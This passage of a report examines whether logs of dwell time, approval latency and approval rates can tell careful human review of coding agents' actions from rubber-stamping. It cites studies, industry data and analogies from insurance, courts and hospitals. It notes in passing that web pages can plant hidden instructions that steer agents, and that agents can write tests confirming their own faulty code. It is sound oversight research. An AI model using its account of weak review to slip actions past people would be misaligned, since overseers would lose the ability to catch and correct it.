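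The first result suggests that the new system didn't make rubber-stamping more common. It is weaker evidence that reviewers weren't rubber-stamping, which is how Rigby and colleagues interpreted it. If one reviewer in ten approved changes unread both before and after the experiment, the average time would be the same. The average can also stay the same if some people start to rush and others slow down. Randomisation still makes the comparison fair, and it meant Meta didn't have to decide how many minutes a good review takes.

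Eyeball Time is a weaker guardrail when diffs are growing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per diff landed by a person rose by 105.9% in a year, while diffs per developer rose by 51%. It attributes over 80% of the growth in diffs to AI agents. If reviewers still spent the same time on each diff, they would be reading about twice as fast, but an alarm on Eyeball Time would not go off. If both increases apply to the same developers' work, there are about 3.1 times as many lines to review per developer. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours has also been falling.

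Meta's response makes comparisons over time harder still. Its RADAR system scores each diff's risk, has a language model review the code, and can land changes that pass every check without human review. It has landed more than 331,000 diffs. If it removes the easy ones from people's queues, the average time spent on the rest should rise even if nobody becomes more careful. Adams and colleagues also report that median "diff review wall time" was 35% lower for RADAR's diffs than for those people reviewed, but this figure includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. A fairer comparison would use active seconds per line for diffs of similar size and risk.

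Google has used active reviewing time to look for conflict, whereas Meta watches for reviews that are too short. Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed 1,317 developers for *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (2020) and compared their answers with review logs. They wanted to see whether the logs could predict "pushback", which is when a reviewer blocks a change in a way that feels like unnecessary conflict. One of their measures was active reviewing time, the time a reviewer spends giving feedback. Together, the measures caught most of the bad experiences but also flagged many reviews in which nothing had gone wrong. A company that rewarded long reviews as a sign of diligence might therefore also reward conflict.

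Reviewers also do useful work outside the review page, such as opening the changed file in an editor or searching for documentation. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes a Google system that combines logs from dozens of tools, including those for writing, testing and reviewing code. The researchers checked measures from the system against diaries that developers kept. A company that uses active time to judge reviews of agents' work would need a similar check, because a reviewer who reads the diff in an unlogged editor will appear to have approved it without reading it.

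### Review speed and later defects

The best-known limit on code review speed is 200 lines an hour. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) called a change "hastily reviewed" if someone approved it faster than that. They took the limit from earlier research on students' programs. They then tested whether the parts of large open-source projects that had many hasty reviews also had more defects after release.

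The researchers counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after a release. To study the quality of reviews rather than whether they took place, they kept only components in which every change had a review. This left enough components to analyse in two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one release of ITK, a toolkit for analysing medical and other images. The researchers also allowed for other likely causes of defects, such as a component's size, complexity and number of earlier defects.

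| Larger share of changes that were | Qt 5.0.0 | Qt 5.1.0 | ITK 4.3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved faster than 200 lines an hour | No significant link | More defects | No significant link |
| Approved without discussion | More defects | More defects | More defects |
| Approved only by their author | More defects | No significant link | No significant link |

Review speed predicted defects in only one of the three releases, while a lack of discussion predicted them in all three. ITK is a weak test because only 24 of its 218 components had any defects, but Qt 5.0.0 had plenty, and review speed didn't predict them there either. In Qt 5.1.0, the researchers estimated that a typical component would contain a defect once about 10% of its changes were reviewed hastily. But they rounded any fraction of a defect up to one, so the estimate before rounding may have been much smaller.

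The way McIntosh and colleagues measured speed may have hidden a stronger link. Reviewers don't record when they start reading, so the researchers timed each review from the upload of the change to its approval. A 300-line change would count as hasty only if someone approved it within 90 minutes of the upload. If a reviewer first opened it hours later and approved it in ten seconds, the review would not count as hasty. The researchers acknowledge that they probably missed many rushed reviews, but they are confident that the ones they flagged were rushed.

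That confidence seems too strong for small changes. At 200 lines an hour, each line takes 18 seconds, so a reviewer who approves a ten-line renaming within two minutes would count as hasty. The limit would also flag a colleague who reviewed the change quickly because they had already discussed it with its author. Halving the limit to 100 lines an hour made little difference to the results, so the data don't show that reviews begin to fail at 200 in particular.

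Another often-quoted limit is about twice as high. The developer blog mikeconley.ca quotes a study in which reviewers who covered fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at uncovering defects. Above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects than average for the amount of code in 87% of cases. As with time spent looking at faulty code, causation may partly run the other way, since a reviewer given faultless code has nothing to write and can finish quickly.

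Speed also matters less if the reviewer knows the code. McIntosh's *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, a later, extended version of the research, found that reviewers' relevant expertise was also significantly linked to defects. An expert may review both faster and better, which would weaken any simple relation between speed and quality.

All this research concerns code that people wrote for other people to review. Discussion may be a less useful sign of human review for agents' pull requests, because another AI tool can post comments without a person's involvement. McIntosh and colleagues excluded comments from automated testers for that reason, and anyone repeating their analysis today would also have to exclude comments from AI reviewers.

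### A 300-line diff approved after four minutes

Suppose the agent in the web shop opens a 300-line pull request at 9:00 and a colleague approves it at 17:00. The colleague had the page open for 25 minutes but was active on it for only four. The measured speed of this review depends on whether it is calculated from the eight hours to approval, the time the page was open, or the active time.

| Clock | Time | Lines per hour | Faster than 200? |
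|---|---|---|---|
| From upload to approval | 8 hours | 37.5 | No |
| While the page was open | 25 minutes | 720 | Yes |
| While the reviewer was active | 4 minutes | 4,500 | Yes |

This review is slow when measured by the method that McIntosh and colleagues used, but more than 22 times faster than their limit when measured by active time.

If each line has about eight words, the diff has about 2,400 words. Adults read an average of 238 words a minute, so the whole diff would take about ten minutes. In four minutes, the colleague could read about 950 words, or 40% of the diff. Reading all of it in that time would require 600 words a minute, and the average is for ordinary prose, which is probably easier to read than code. If the log captured all of the colleague's reading, they almost certainly didn't read the whole diff.

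The recorded time may leave out some of the colleague's review. A short idle cut-off may have removed minutes when they were reading without moving the mouse. They may also have read part of the code in an editor, or studied an earlier version of the pull request the day before and returned only to check the last correction.

Four minutes could still be enough to check the risky part properly. Perhaps 280 of the lines rename a variable and update test data, while 20 change how the shop checks login tokens. Those 20 lines contain about 160 words, which take 40 seconds to read, so the colleague could read them five times and have 40 seconds left to skim the rest. Counting only those lines, the review ran at 300 lines an hour, which is still over the limit but not absurd. A colleague who divided the four minutes evenly across all the lines would spend only 16 seconds on those 20.

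Total speed can't distinguish these two colleagues, but dwell time on each file might. A short total is much less worrying if the log shows that the file with the login check was on the screen for three minutes. If that file was never on the screen, the approval is worrying even if the colleague spent half an hour on the rest. Someone has to decide which parts are risky, though, and software that makes the decision could miss the same danger as the reviewer, because the deleted expiry check is a single line and the lines around it may look routine.

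A minimum reading time is also easy to satisfy without reading. Once reviewers know that ten minutes looks better than four, some will leave the page open and scroll occasionally. Active time is more reliable when people have no reason to manipulate it, as in Meta's experiments on its own tools, than when a manager uses it to rate them.

### Reviewing the code but not the actions

Some of an agent's actions, such as deleting customer records or sending data to an outside service, don't appear in the diff, so even a perfect record of how someone read it wouldn't show whether they reviewed those actions.

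In the survey that Wu and colleagues ran in August and September 2026, 61% of careful code reviewers (64 of 105) often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers (65 of 97). This is little evidence that careful code reviewers also check these actions more closely.

The difference of six percentage points is not statistically significant, but the survey can't show that the two habits are unrelated. The odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful code reviewers' odds of approving actions loosely could be anywhere from less than half those of other developers to somewhat higher. The "at least one type" measure is also crude, because a developer who loosely approves only web searches counts the same as one who loosely approves everything.

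The share of people who often approved actions without close review varied by type of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected services. People seem somewhat more careful when the danger is obvious. The risks of internet use are less obvious, but a web page can contain hidden instructions that steer the agent, and a request to an outside service can carry private data.

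Developers who said they specifically inspected diffs, rather than reviewed carefully in general, were stricter about approving some dangerous actions. The link was significant for four types: reading sensitive files, using personal or confidential data, changing production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Another possible explanation is that asking about a specific practice identifies careful people better than asking how careful they are. In Khojah and colleagues' labelling experiment, too, reviewers' descriptions of their own care were a poor guide to their gaze.

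Of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also approved six of the seven types of action more loosely than other developers. These are associations in a single survey, and some loose approvals are reasonable, for example when the command is familiar or the agent works in a sandbox. But the findings are a reason not to assume that experienced people in serious jobs are checking agents' work.

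Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions. Most of the others may have no convenient record to inspect later, let alone a record of whether anyone inspected it.

### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their 17 interviewees rarely watched agents in real time. When they looked at the action log or the agent's stated reasoning, they mostly skimmed it, and they noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. By contrast, 57% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey a year later reported that they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The interviewees gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may have made watching seem unnecessary. Twelve of the 17 also worked for one company. Neither study measured how long people spent looking at the agents' work.

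The interviewees did much more checking after the agent finished, and they used several shortcuts, each of which would leave a different trace in a log.

- **Reading the plan instead of the work.** One developer looked only at the agent's plan and the result, and didn't care what the agent did in between. A log would show a long look at the plan and almost none at the tool outputs. This works only if the agent follows its plan.
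- **Looking at a few telling details.** Another developer read the names and inputs of all the new functions before sending code to colleagues, and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. Coverage would be high and dwell time short, much as it would be for someone who scrolled through without reading.
- **Asking for another view.** One developer had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. The time spent on the diagram is real review time, but a measure that covers only the diff would miss it.
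- **Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory.** A developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier used an agent to write a feature in it. They reviewed every line, and the lines looked fine to them.

The last case is the most troubling for any measure of time or coverage. The developer would have had full coverage and probably a long dwell time, but admitted to being unable to judge Go code. Nobody could tell this review from an expert's using the log alone, although a company could at least combine the log with a record of who has worked in Go before.

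Other interviewees read everything. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Rereading was a common burden, since an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review it again. After the third round, a short look may mean the reviewer is concentrating on what changed or has given up. The log would need to compare each version with the one the reviewer last saw and count only the new lines.

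### What opening a tool output shows

Tool outputs are often the only evidence of what an action did. In the web shop, the developer expects `clear_sessions.py` to delete a few hundred old sessions, but the output contains the line "48,210 sessions deleted". The diff would look the same if the script had worked properly, so only someone who sees the output will know that most customers have just lost their sessions.

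An interface can record whether the user saw a particular line of output only if it controls the display. A plain terminal prints the text whether or not anyone is there. An interface that collapses each output behind a button can record who expanded it, how long they kept it open and how far they scrolled. This gives better data but may leave users less informed, since some would have noticed the line in passing if it had been on the screen. One compromise would be to collapse routine outputs and always display those from commands that change something outside the project.

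The number of outputs a user opens is a poor measure of how closely they review an agent's work. In the 60-action session described earlier, three actions changed a live database. A user who opened 30 outputs from actions that only read files would have a higher count than one who opened only the three database outputs, but would have missed the actions that mattered.

| | First user | Second user |
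|---|---|---|
| All outputs opened | 30 of 60 (50%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Database outputs opened | 0 of 3 (0%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Viewing time is also a less useful measure for tool outputs than for diffs. It takes a second or two to see that 48,210 is the wrong number, while a 200-line error message may take several minutes to understand. For short outputs, the important measure is whether the user opened them before the agent did anything that depended on them. If the action that produced the output can't be reversed, opening the output is too late to prevent the damage, and the user would have needed to read the script before it ran.

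Test results are the outputs that developers rely on most. Several interviewees treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one described reading test results as easier than going through the code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38% relied on automated tests or similar checks when they reviewed agents' code, compared with 56% who inspected diffs. Rerunning the tests is a sign of active checking that software can easily log. It may also reveal a fault that hours of reading would not, but only if the tests check for that fault.

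An agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. If its code wrongly accepts expired login tokens, its test may confirm that they work. In *Position*, a paper about the neglect of users in research on coding agents, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are not independent evidence, since someone has to check whether they match what the user wanted, and that task falls to the user. They also show that agents' patches tend to be longer than the reference solutions to the same problems, so the user has more to read. A log that recorded who wrote each test, and whether a person had opened it, would make a passing result easier to interpret.

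A reassuring output can also be wrong. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, followed a healthcare business whose operator had no training in software engineering and built its platform with coding agents. Because she couldn't realistically review the code herself, she relied on tests, monitoring software and separate reviewing agents. Some of these failed without visible signs. One audit stopped running but reported no failure. Several monitors confirmed that steps in a backup had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. If 10 of 100 checks never ran and 88 passed, such a report would give a pass rate of 98% instead of 88%.

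Opening that report would not have helped much, since the missing checks were not in it. The operator's more useful habit was to have specific failures recreated to confirm that the tests would catch them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator explained. In the web shop, a developer could run the login test with an expired token and see whether the test fails. This takes a few minutes, leaves a clear trace in the log, and is better evidence of careful review than spending the same time with the test results open.

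Better displays of an agent's actions make inspection time even harder to interpret, because they can both speed up error finding and raise false confidence, as the redesigned record did in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. If inspection times fell after a company introduced such a display, the company could not tell from the log alone whether its staff were finding the same errors faster or becoming confident too soon. It would have to check some of their verdicts against known errors, and ask how confident they were before telling them the answer.

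## What the delay before an approval measures

Approval latency is the time between a request and the decision on it. It is an attractive measure of care because it doesn't require a camera or a recording of scrolling. Most systems already store the time of the decision, and many also store the time of the request. But the person may have spent most of the delay on something else.

### Six parts of one delay

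Before approving an agent's request, a person has to be at the screen and notice the request. They may then read it, check something elsewhere and make up their mind before pressing a key. Dividing the delay into these steps would require a timestamp for the end of each one.

| Part of the delay | Event that ends it | Do logs usually include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting unseen | The request appears in a window the person is using | Rarely |
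| Noticing | The person first looks at the request | Only with eye tracking |
| Reading | The person stops looking at the request | Only with eye tracking |
| Checking elsewhere | The person comes back from the script, test results or other material | Only if someone links the logs of several tools |
| Deciding | The person makes up their mind | No |
| Clicking | The software receives the answer | Yes |

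The parts can also overlap or repeat, since people often decide while they read, or return to a request several times.

Suppose the agent in the web shop asks to run `python clear_sessions.py`. The developer is busy in another window for 190 seconds, then takes 2 seconds to notice the prompt, 3 to read it, 40 to read the script in an editor, 4 to decide and 1 to press the key. The latency is 240 seconds, of which 79% is waiting. A second developer keeps the prompt open while reading email on a phone and then approves it, and the log shows the same 240 seconds.

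Adding one timestamp can make the comparison worse. If the software started the clock when the developer brought up the agent's window, the first developer's latency would fall to 50 seconds while the second's stayed at 240, and the second, who was careless, would look nearly five times as thorough. Ranking them correctly requires a record of who opened the script.

### Seconds for a prompt, hours for a pull request

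A developer who is watching the agent may answer a permission prompt within seconds, and much of that time then goes to noticing the prompt and pressing the key. If those two steps together take one second, a two-second approval leaves one second for reading and a three-second approval leaves two.

Most of the delay before a pull request is approved may be time spent waiting in a queue. The colleague who approved the 300-line diff after eight hours had the page open for 25 minutes, so about 95% of the delay passed with the page closed. Doubling the colleague's four minutes of active reading would have increased the delay by less than 1%. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites research in which pull requests co-written by AI merged faster and drew fewer comments than those written by people alone, but either shorter waits or shorter reads could explain the faster merging.

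A few very long waits can also dominate an average. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of recorded coding-agent sessions, found that the median wait for a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, while the mean was 46.7 minutes, because some people left sessions open for hours or days. These waits made up 92% of all session time, but only 64% when the researchers capped each wait at one hour. They were waits for new instructions, not approvals, but an approval request left overnight would distort an average in the same way.

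Utah's courts have partly solved this problem. Police there request search warrants through a website that records, to the second, when an officer submits a request, when a judge first opens it and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the submission and decision times alone would have been useless for measuring review, because they don't show when the judge began to read. Using the opening time, the researchers calculated a median of just over three minutes from opening to decision across 33,465 requests. This interval is an upper limit on reading time, since it includes any interruptions and edits to the warrant. The researchers know of no other state that keeps the opening time.

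No one appears to have published the distribution of times people take to answer agents' permission prompts. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) lists median confirmation time among the planned measurements for a system that checks agents' actions against signed authorisations, but reports no results yet.

The nearest available figures come from *TraceLab*. For most tool calls, Codex reports both the total duration and how long the tool itself ran. The researchers subtracted the second from the first for 253,391 calls, leaving a remainder that includes any wait for approval and technical delays such as starting the command. The median remainder was 0.13 seconds, and for 90% of calls it was at most 0.24 seconds, which is too short for a person to read and answer a prompt. At least nine in ten calls therefore probably ran without a new human decision.

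For the slowest 1% of calls, the remainder was 10 seconds or more. The researchers suspect that approvals explain this, but some of those approvals may have been automatic, so the data can't show whether a typical person takes two seconds or twenty to approve a call.

### The same task on four displays

One experiment does give approval times for people, and they depended heavily on what was on the screen. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or refuse requests from an AI agent. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half of the requests were unsafe. The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four displays:

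- **Short description:** a brief summary of the action.
- **Exact action:** the summary and the precise inputs to the tool.
- **Chronological log:** all of this, the user's original instructions about what was allowed, and a list of earlier events in time order.
- **Organised display:** the same facts as the log, with the events that mattered linked to a statement of what the action would do.

| Display | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
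|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Chronological log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Organised display | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Across the first three displays, slower decisions went with fewer unsafe approvals, but the extra time was not necessarily what helped. People with the short description often lacked the facts they needed, which another 20 seconds of reading would not have supplied. With the organised display, people decided faster than with the log and approved fewer unsafe requests, so a company that measured care by latency would have preferred the log.

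The organised display's advantage is uncertain, however. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and people, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Only 20 people used each display, and the analysis was exploratory. The evidence that the organised display saved time is a little stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

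The times probably don't apply to ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe and people have less reason to be suspicious. The experiment also compared displays rather than fast and slow reviewers using the same display, so it can't show whether slower reviewers are better.

Latency therefore needs some adjustment before anyone compares it across interfaces. A simple method is to divide each latency by the median for similar requests on the same display:

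relative latency = time taken / median time for that display and type of request

A 25-second approval takes about 1.5 times the median for the short description, but about 0.65 times the median for the log. Comparing each approval with the median for its screen identifies people who are unusually fast. It can't show that the usual speed is adequate, because if everyone approves without proper review, the median will be too short as well.

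### Too fast to have read

Latency does support one strong inference. If someone approves a request in less time than they would need to read it, they did not base the decision on reading all of it in that time. The shortest believable reading time is

minimum reading time = number of words / fastest plausible reading speed

Suppose a prompt displays all 120 words of `clear_sessions.py`. Reading them at 650 words a minute, far above the average adult speed, would take 11 seconds. A developer who sees the script for the first time and approves it after 4 seconds can have read at most 43 words.

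Missing timestamps do little harm here, because reading time can't be longer than the whole latency. If the whole latency is too short for someone to have read the text, it doesn't matter how much of it was waiting. Unseen waiting time can make the test miss people who didn't read, but it can't make the test flag someone who read everything, as long as the latency is measured from when the text first became available. If the developer watched the agent write the script five minutes earlier, the measurement has to start then.

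The Utah researchers applied this test to approved warrants, assuming reading speeds of 350 to 650 words a minute because judges probably read legal documents faster than most people. Even if judges read 650 words a minute, they approved a substantial share of requests too quickly to have read the officer's whole statement. One in ten approvals took less than 57 seconds.

Judges may not have needed to read all of that text. Requests for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers follow a template, and some differ only in names, places and dates. But the researchers' main findings on review time changed little when they accounted for standard wording and near-identical requests. They concede they have no standard for how long a proper review should take. Their figures therefore show that judges often skipped part of the document, but not that the warrants lacked legal grounds.

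The researchers also found almost no correlation between the length of a request and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match). If judges read every word, longer requests should take longer. But this evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers removed only reviews that lasted more than 60 hours. A few requests that judges opened and forgot for an afternoon could hide a real relationship among the rest. When the researchers accounted for other factors, length was statistically significantly associated with review time.

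Judges took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds to deny a request and 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve one. The researchers think that judges expect to approve a request but slow down when something looks wrong. Judges also have to explain a denial, which takes time. For the same reason, anyone analysing responses to agents' prompts should avoid comparing the time taken by a one-key approval with the time taken by a refusal that requires typing.

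The test fails for the prompts that display the least. The command `python clear_sessions.py` takes about a second to read, so almost every human approval allows enough time to read it, even if the developer never opened the script.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known accusation of rubber-stamping that relies on review speed concerns Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis with the test or procedure and flagged mismatches, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing a batch of 50 took about 10 seconds.

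The volume alone makes individual review implausible. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Reviewing each for one minute would have taken about 2,000 hours, but those two months contained only 1,416. This inference requires only a count of decisions per person, not timestamps. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes a lawsuit's similar argument that only bulk confirmation of the software's decisions could be so fast.

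Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller reply that July, Cigna (2023) described the process as simple code matching that speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap services. According to the company's list of facts, the process covers about 50 tests and procedures, takes place after treatment and automatically pays 94% of the claims. Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but the list doesn't include review times.

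These accounts differ mainly over what counts as a review. If the only question is whether two codes match, a doctor has almost nothing to read, and 1.2 seconds may be enough to confirm the software's answer, but not to open a patient's file and apply medical judgement. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law.

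The speed does not show how many denials were wrong. Axios reported that about 80% of the denials that customers appealed were overturned. But Cigna had expected only 5% of customers whose claims were denied to appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so.

Batch approvals would cause the same problem in an agent's log. If a developer approves 50 waiting actions with one key press, software could record 50 decisions with tiny gaps between them, although the developer made only one. A log should give such approvals a shared identifier so that nobody mistakes them for separate reviews.

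Managers can also set targets for latency. A later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to authorise treatment in advance. Some medical directors objected that they couldn't do the job well in that time. When managers set the pace, a short latency may reflect the target more than how careful the reviewer wanted to be.

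### When a fast approval may be sound

Hospitals have studied quick approvals for longer than software companies have. Their record systems interrupt doctors with pop-up alerts, for example when a prescription conflicts with an allergy. In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) proposed measuring how long each alert stays open before the doctor dismisses it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) measured this for 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Doctors and other clinicians closed 67% of alerts about inpatients in under 3 seconds.

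Whether 3 seconds is too fast depends on the alert. A seven-word reminder to offer sunglasses to a patient with dilated eyes takes under 2 seconds to read at average speed. A 36-word alert about a missing dosing weight would take more than 3 seconds even at 650 words a minute. A doctor who closed that alert within 3 seconds can't have read it all, though they wouldn't need to if they had already seen it twenty times.

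The time also depended on how clinicians had to answer the alert. Inpatient alerts that they could accept with one click stayed open for a median of 2.2 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for those that required a typed or menu response. Safety alerts stayed open for 5.2 seconds and other alerts for 2.6 seconds. Clinicians may have taken safety alerts more seriously, but these alerts were also rarer and more likely to require a longer response.

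When the hospitals introduced an alert about high blood pressure, the median viewing time fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds in the third, and stayed there. Clinicians may have learned to recognise the alert and answer it efficiently, or they may have stopped reading it. Elias and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations because they did not measure whether longer viewing led to better care.

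*An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) measured both how long people kept alerts open and whether they answered them correctly. The 127 university students first entered 60 simulated prescriptions, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of them. They all then entered the same 20 prescriptions, 10 of which set off an alert. Students who had seen few alerts kept the new ones open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.2 seconds for those who had seen the most. Both groups answered about 86 to 87% of the new alerts correctly, and how long an alert stayed open did not predict whether the answer was right.

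This is some evidence that people can speed up without getting worse. But the students were inexperienced and had been told to work quickly, and their odds of answering correctly were about 4.5 times as high when the right response was to override an irrelevant alert as when it was to cancel a wrong prescription. People who approve agents' requests may have a similar weakness, since approving is usually both correct and the quickest way to continue.

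A developer's quick approval can likewise be sound if the command is familiar, if they have already seen the relevant output, or if the agent is working in a sandbox. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that practitioners adjusted their scrutiny to the risk of the action, their familiarity with the agent and the environment it was working in. An organisation could allow for some of this by comparing how long a developer takes to approve risky, unfamiliar requests with how long the same developer takes to approve routine ones. Approving both kinds equally quickly would be more worrying than having a fast median approval time.

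Software can also record some of the checking that people do outside the prompt. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that doctors could open when they chose, and found that the doctors went straight from the alert to the patient's record in 34% of cases. The share was 28% for alerts that only gave information and 55% for those that recommended a medication. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a log showing that the developer opened `clear_sessions.py` between the prompt and the approval. A developer who approves five seconds after returning from that file has the same delay at the prompt as one who approves in five seconds without opening it, but only the first has seen what the command would delete.

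## Whether logs alone can tell careful review from rubber-stamping

The approval rate is the simplest figure to calculate from an approval log. Because Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, Anthropic suspected that many were approving by reflex, although it also thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands. Either could produce the same rate. If 3% of prompts deserve a refusal, a group of perfect reviewers would approve 97%, but so would a group in which two-thirds of people approve everything unread and the rest refuse 9%.

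The 39% rejection rate for plans is good evidence that many people read plans, but weak evidence that they have stopped reading prompts. A plan proposes a way of doing the work, and a developer may reject a safe one because they would rather do it differently. A prompt to approve a command that runs the tests leaves little to disagree about, so someone who read both with equal care would still reject far more plans.

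A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% earlier in 2026. If that figure and the later 97% cover comparable prompts, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. People may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have changed which commands still produce a prompt.

### Allow rules and the prompts that remain

An allow rule is a stored instruction to run matching commands without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules cover a single harmless command, but 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad in practice. If these are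 shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In the web shop, a rule for Python would let `python clear_sessions.py` run without a prompt.

Such rules can make a developer look stricter when the developer is actually reviewing less. Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts, refusing 9 of the 900 that run Python and 21 of the other 100. The developer then writes a rule that allows all Python commands. If the agent's next 1,000 requests are similar, the log changes as follows.

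| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 1,000 | 100 |
| Refusals | 30 | 21 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 79% |
| Commands that run without a prompt | 0 | 900 |

The approval rate falls by 18 points, yet nobody now sees the nine Python commands that the developer would have refused. A rule that covered the other 100 commands would raise the approval rate to 99%, again with no change in how carefully the developer reads.

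Some users produce hardly any approvals to analyse. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Reports of trouble can't show how often allowing everything ends badly, but some of the worst lapses they describe leave no human decision in the log.

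People who let an agent do more without approval may still be supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That may be right, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users were catching dangerous actions.

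A long record of approvals does not show that someone trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure. A tool that learned from such a record to stop asking for approval could therefore treat fatigue as a preference for not being asked.

### How much 100 approvals in a row prove

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a record favours one explanation over another:

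likelihood ratio = probability of the record if the person rubber-stamps / probability of the record if the person reviews carefully

Suppose the record is 100 approvals in a row. Someone who approves everything unread is certain to produce it, so the top of the fraction is 1. Suppose also that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that careful reviewers refuse 90% of dangerous prompts and nothing else. They then refuse any given prompt with a probability of 0.0009, and the ratio is

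1 / (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.09

This is almost no evidence at all. Careful reviewers would produce the same record 91% of the time, simply because nothing dangerous came up.

Now suppose that careful reviewers refuse 3% of all prompts, nearly always for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong file name or a slow command they don't need. The ratio becomes

1 / (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 21

To turn a ratio into a probability, a manager also needs a starting estimate. The table assumes that one reviewer in five rubber-stamps.

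| What careful reviewers refuse | Likelihood ratio | Probability of rubber-stamping after 100 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of dangerous prompts only | 1.09 | 21% |
| 3% of all prompts | 21 | 84% |

Under the assumption in the first row, reaching a ratio of 21 would take about 3,400 consecutive approvals. The same log can therefore justify no suspicion or a lot, depending on the assumption, and nobody can tell from the log which assumption is right. An organisation would have to know who its careful reviewers are before it could measure how often they refuse ordinary requests.

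The 97% average combines everyone's decisions, so it doesn't settle this. If two-thirds of users approve everything and the careful third refuse 9% of prompts, the average is still 97%, but a user from the first group is about 12,000 times as likely as a careful one to approve 100 prompts in a row. The figure of 1 dangerous prompt in 1,000 is a guess. In the autonomy research, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls made through its public programming interface were irreversible, and most of those were presumably what the user wanted. But many harmless calls never trigger a permission prompt, so dangerous calls could be more common among those that do.

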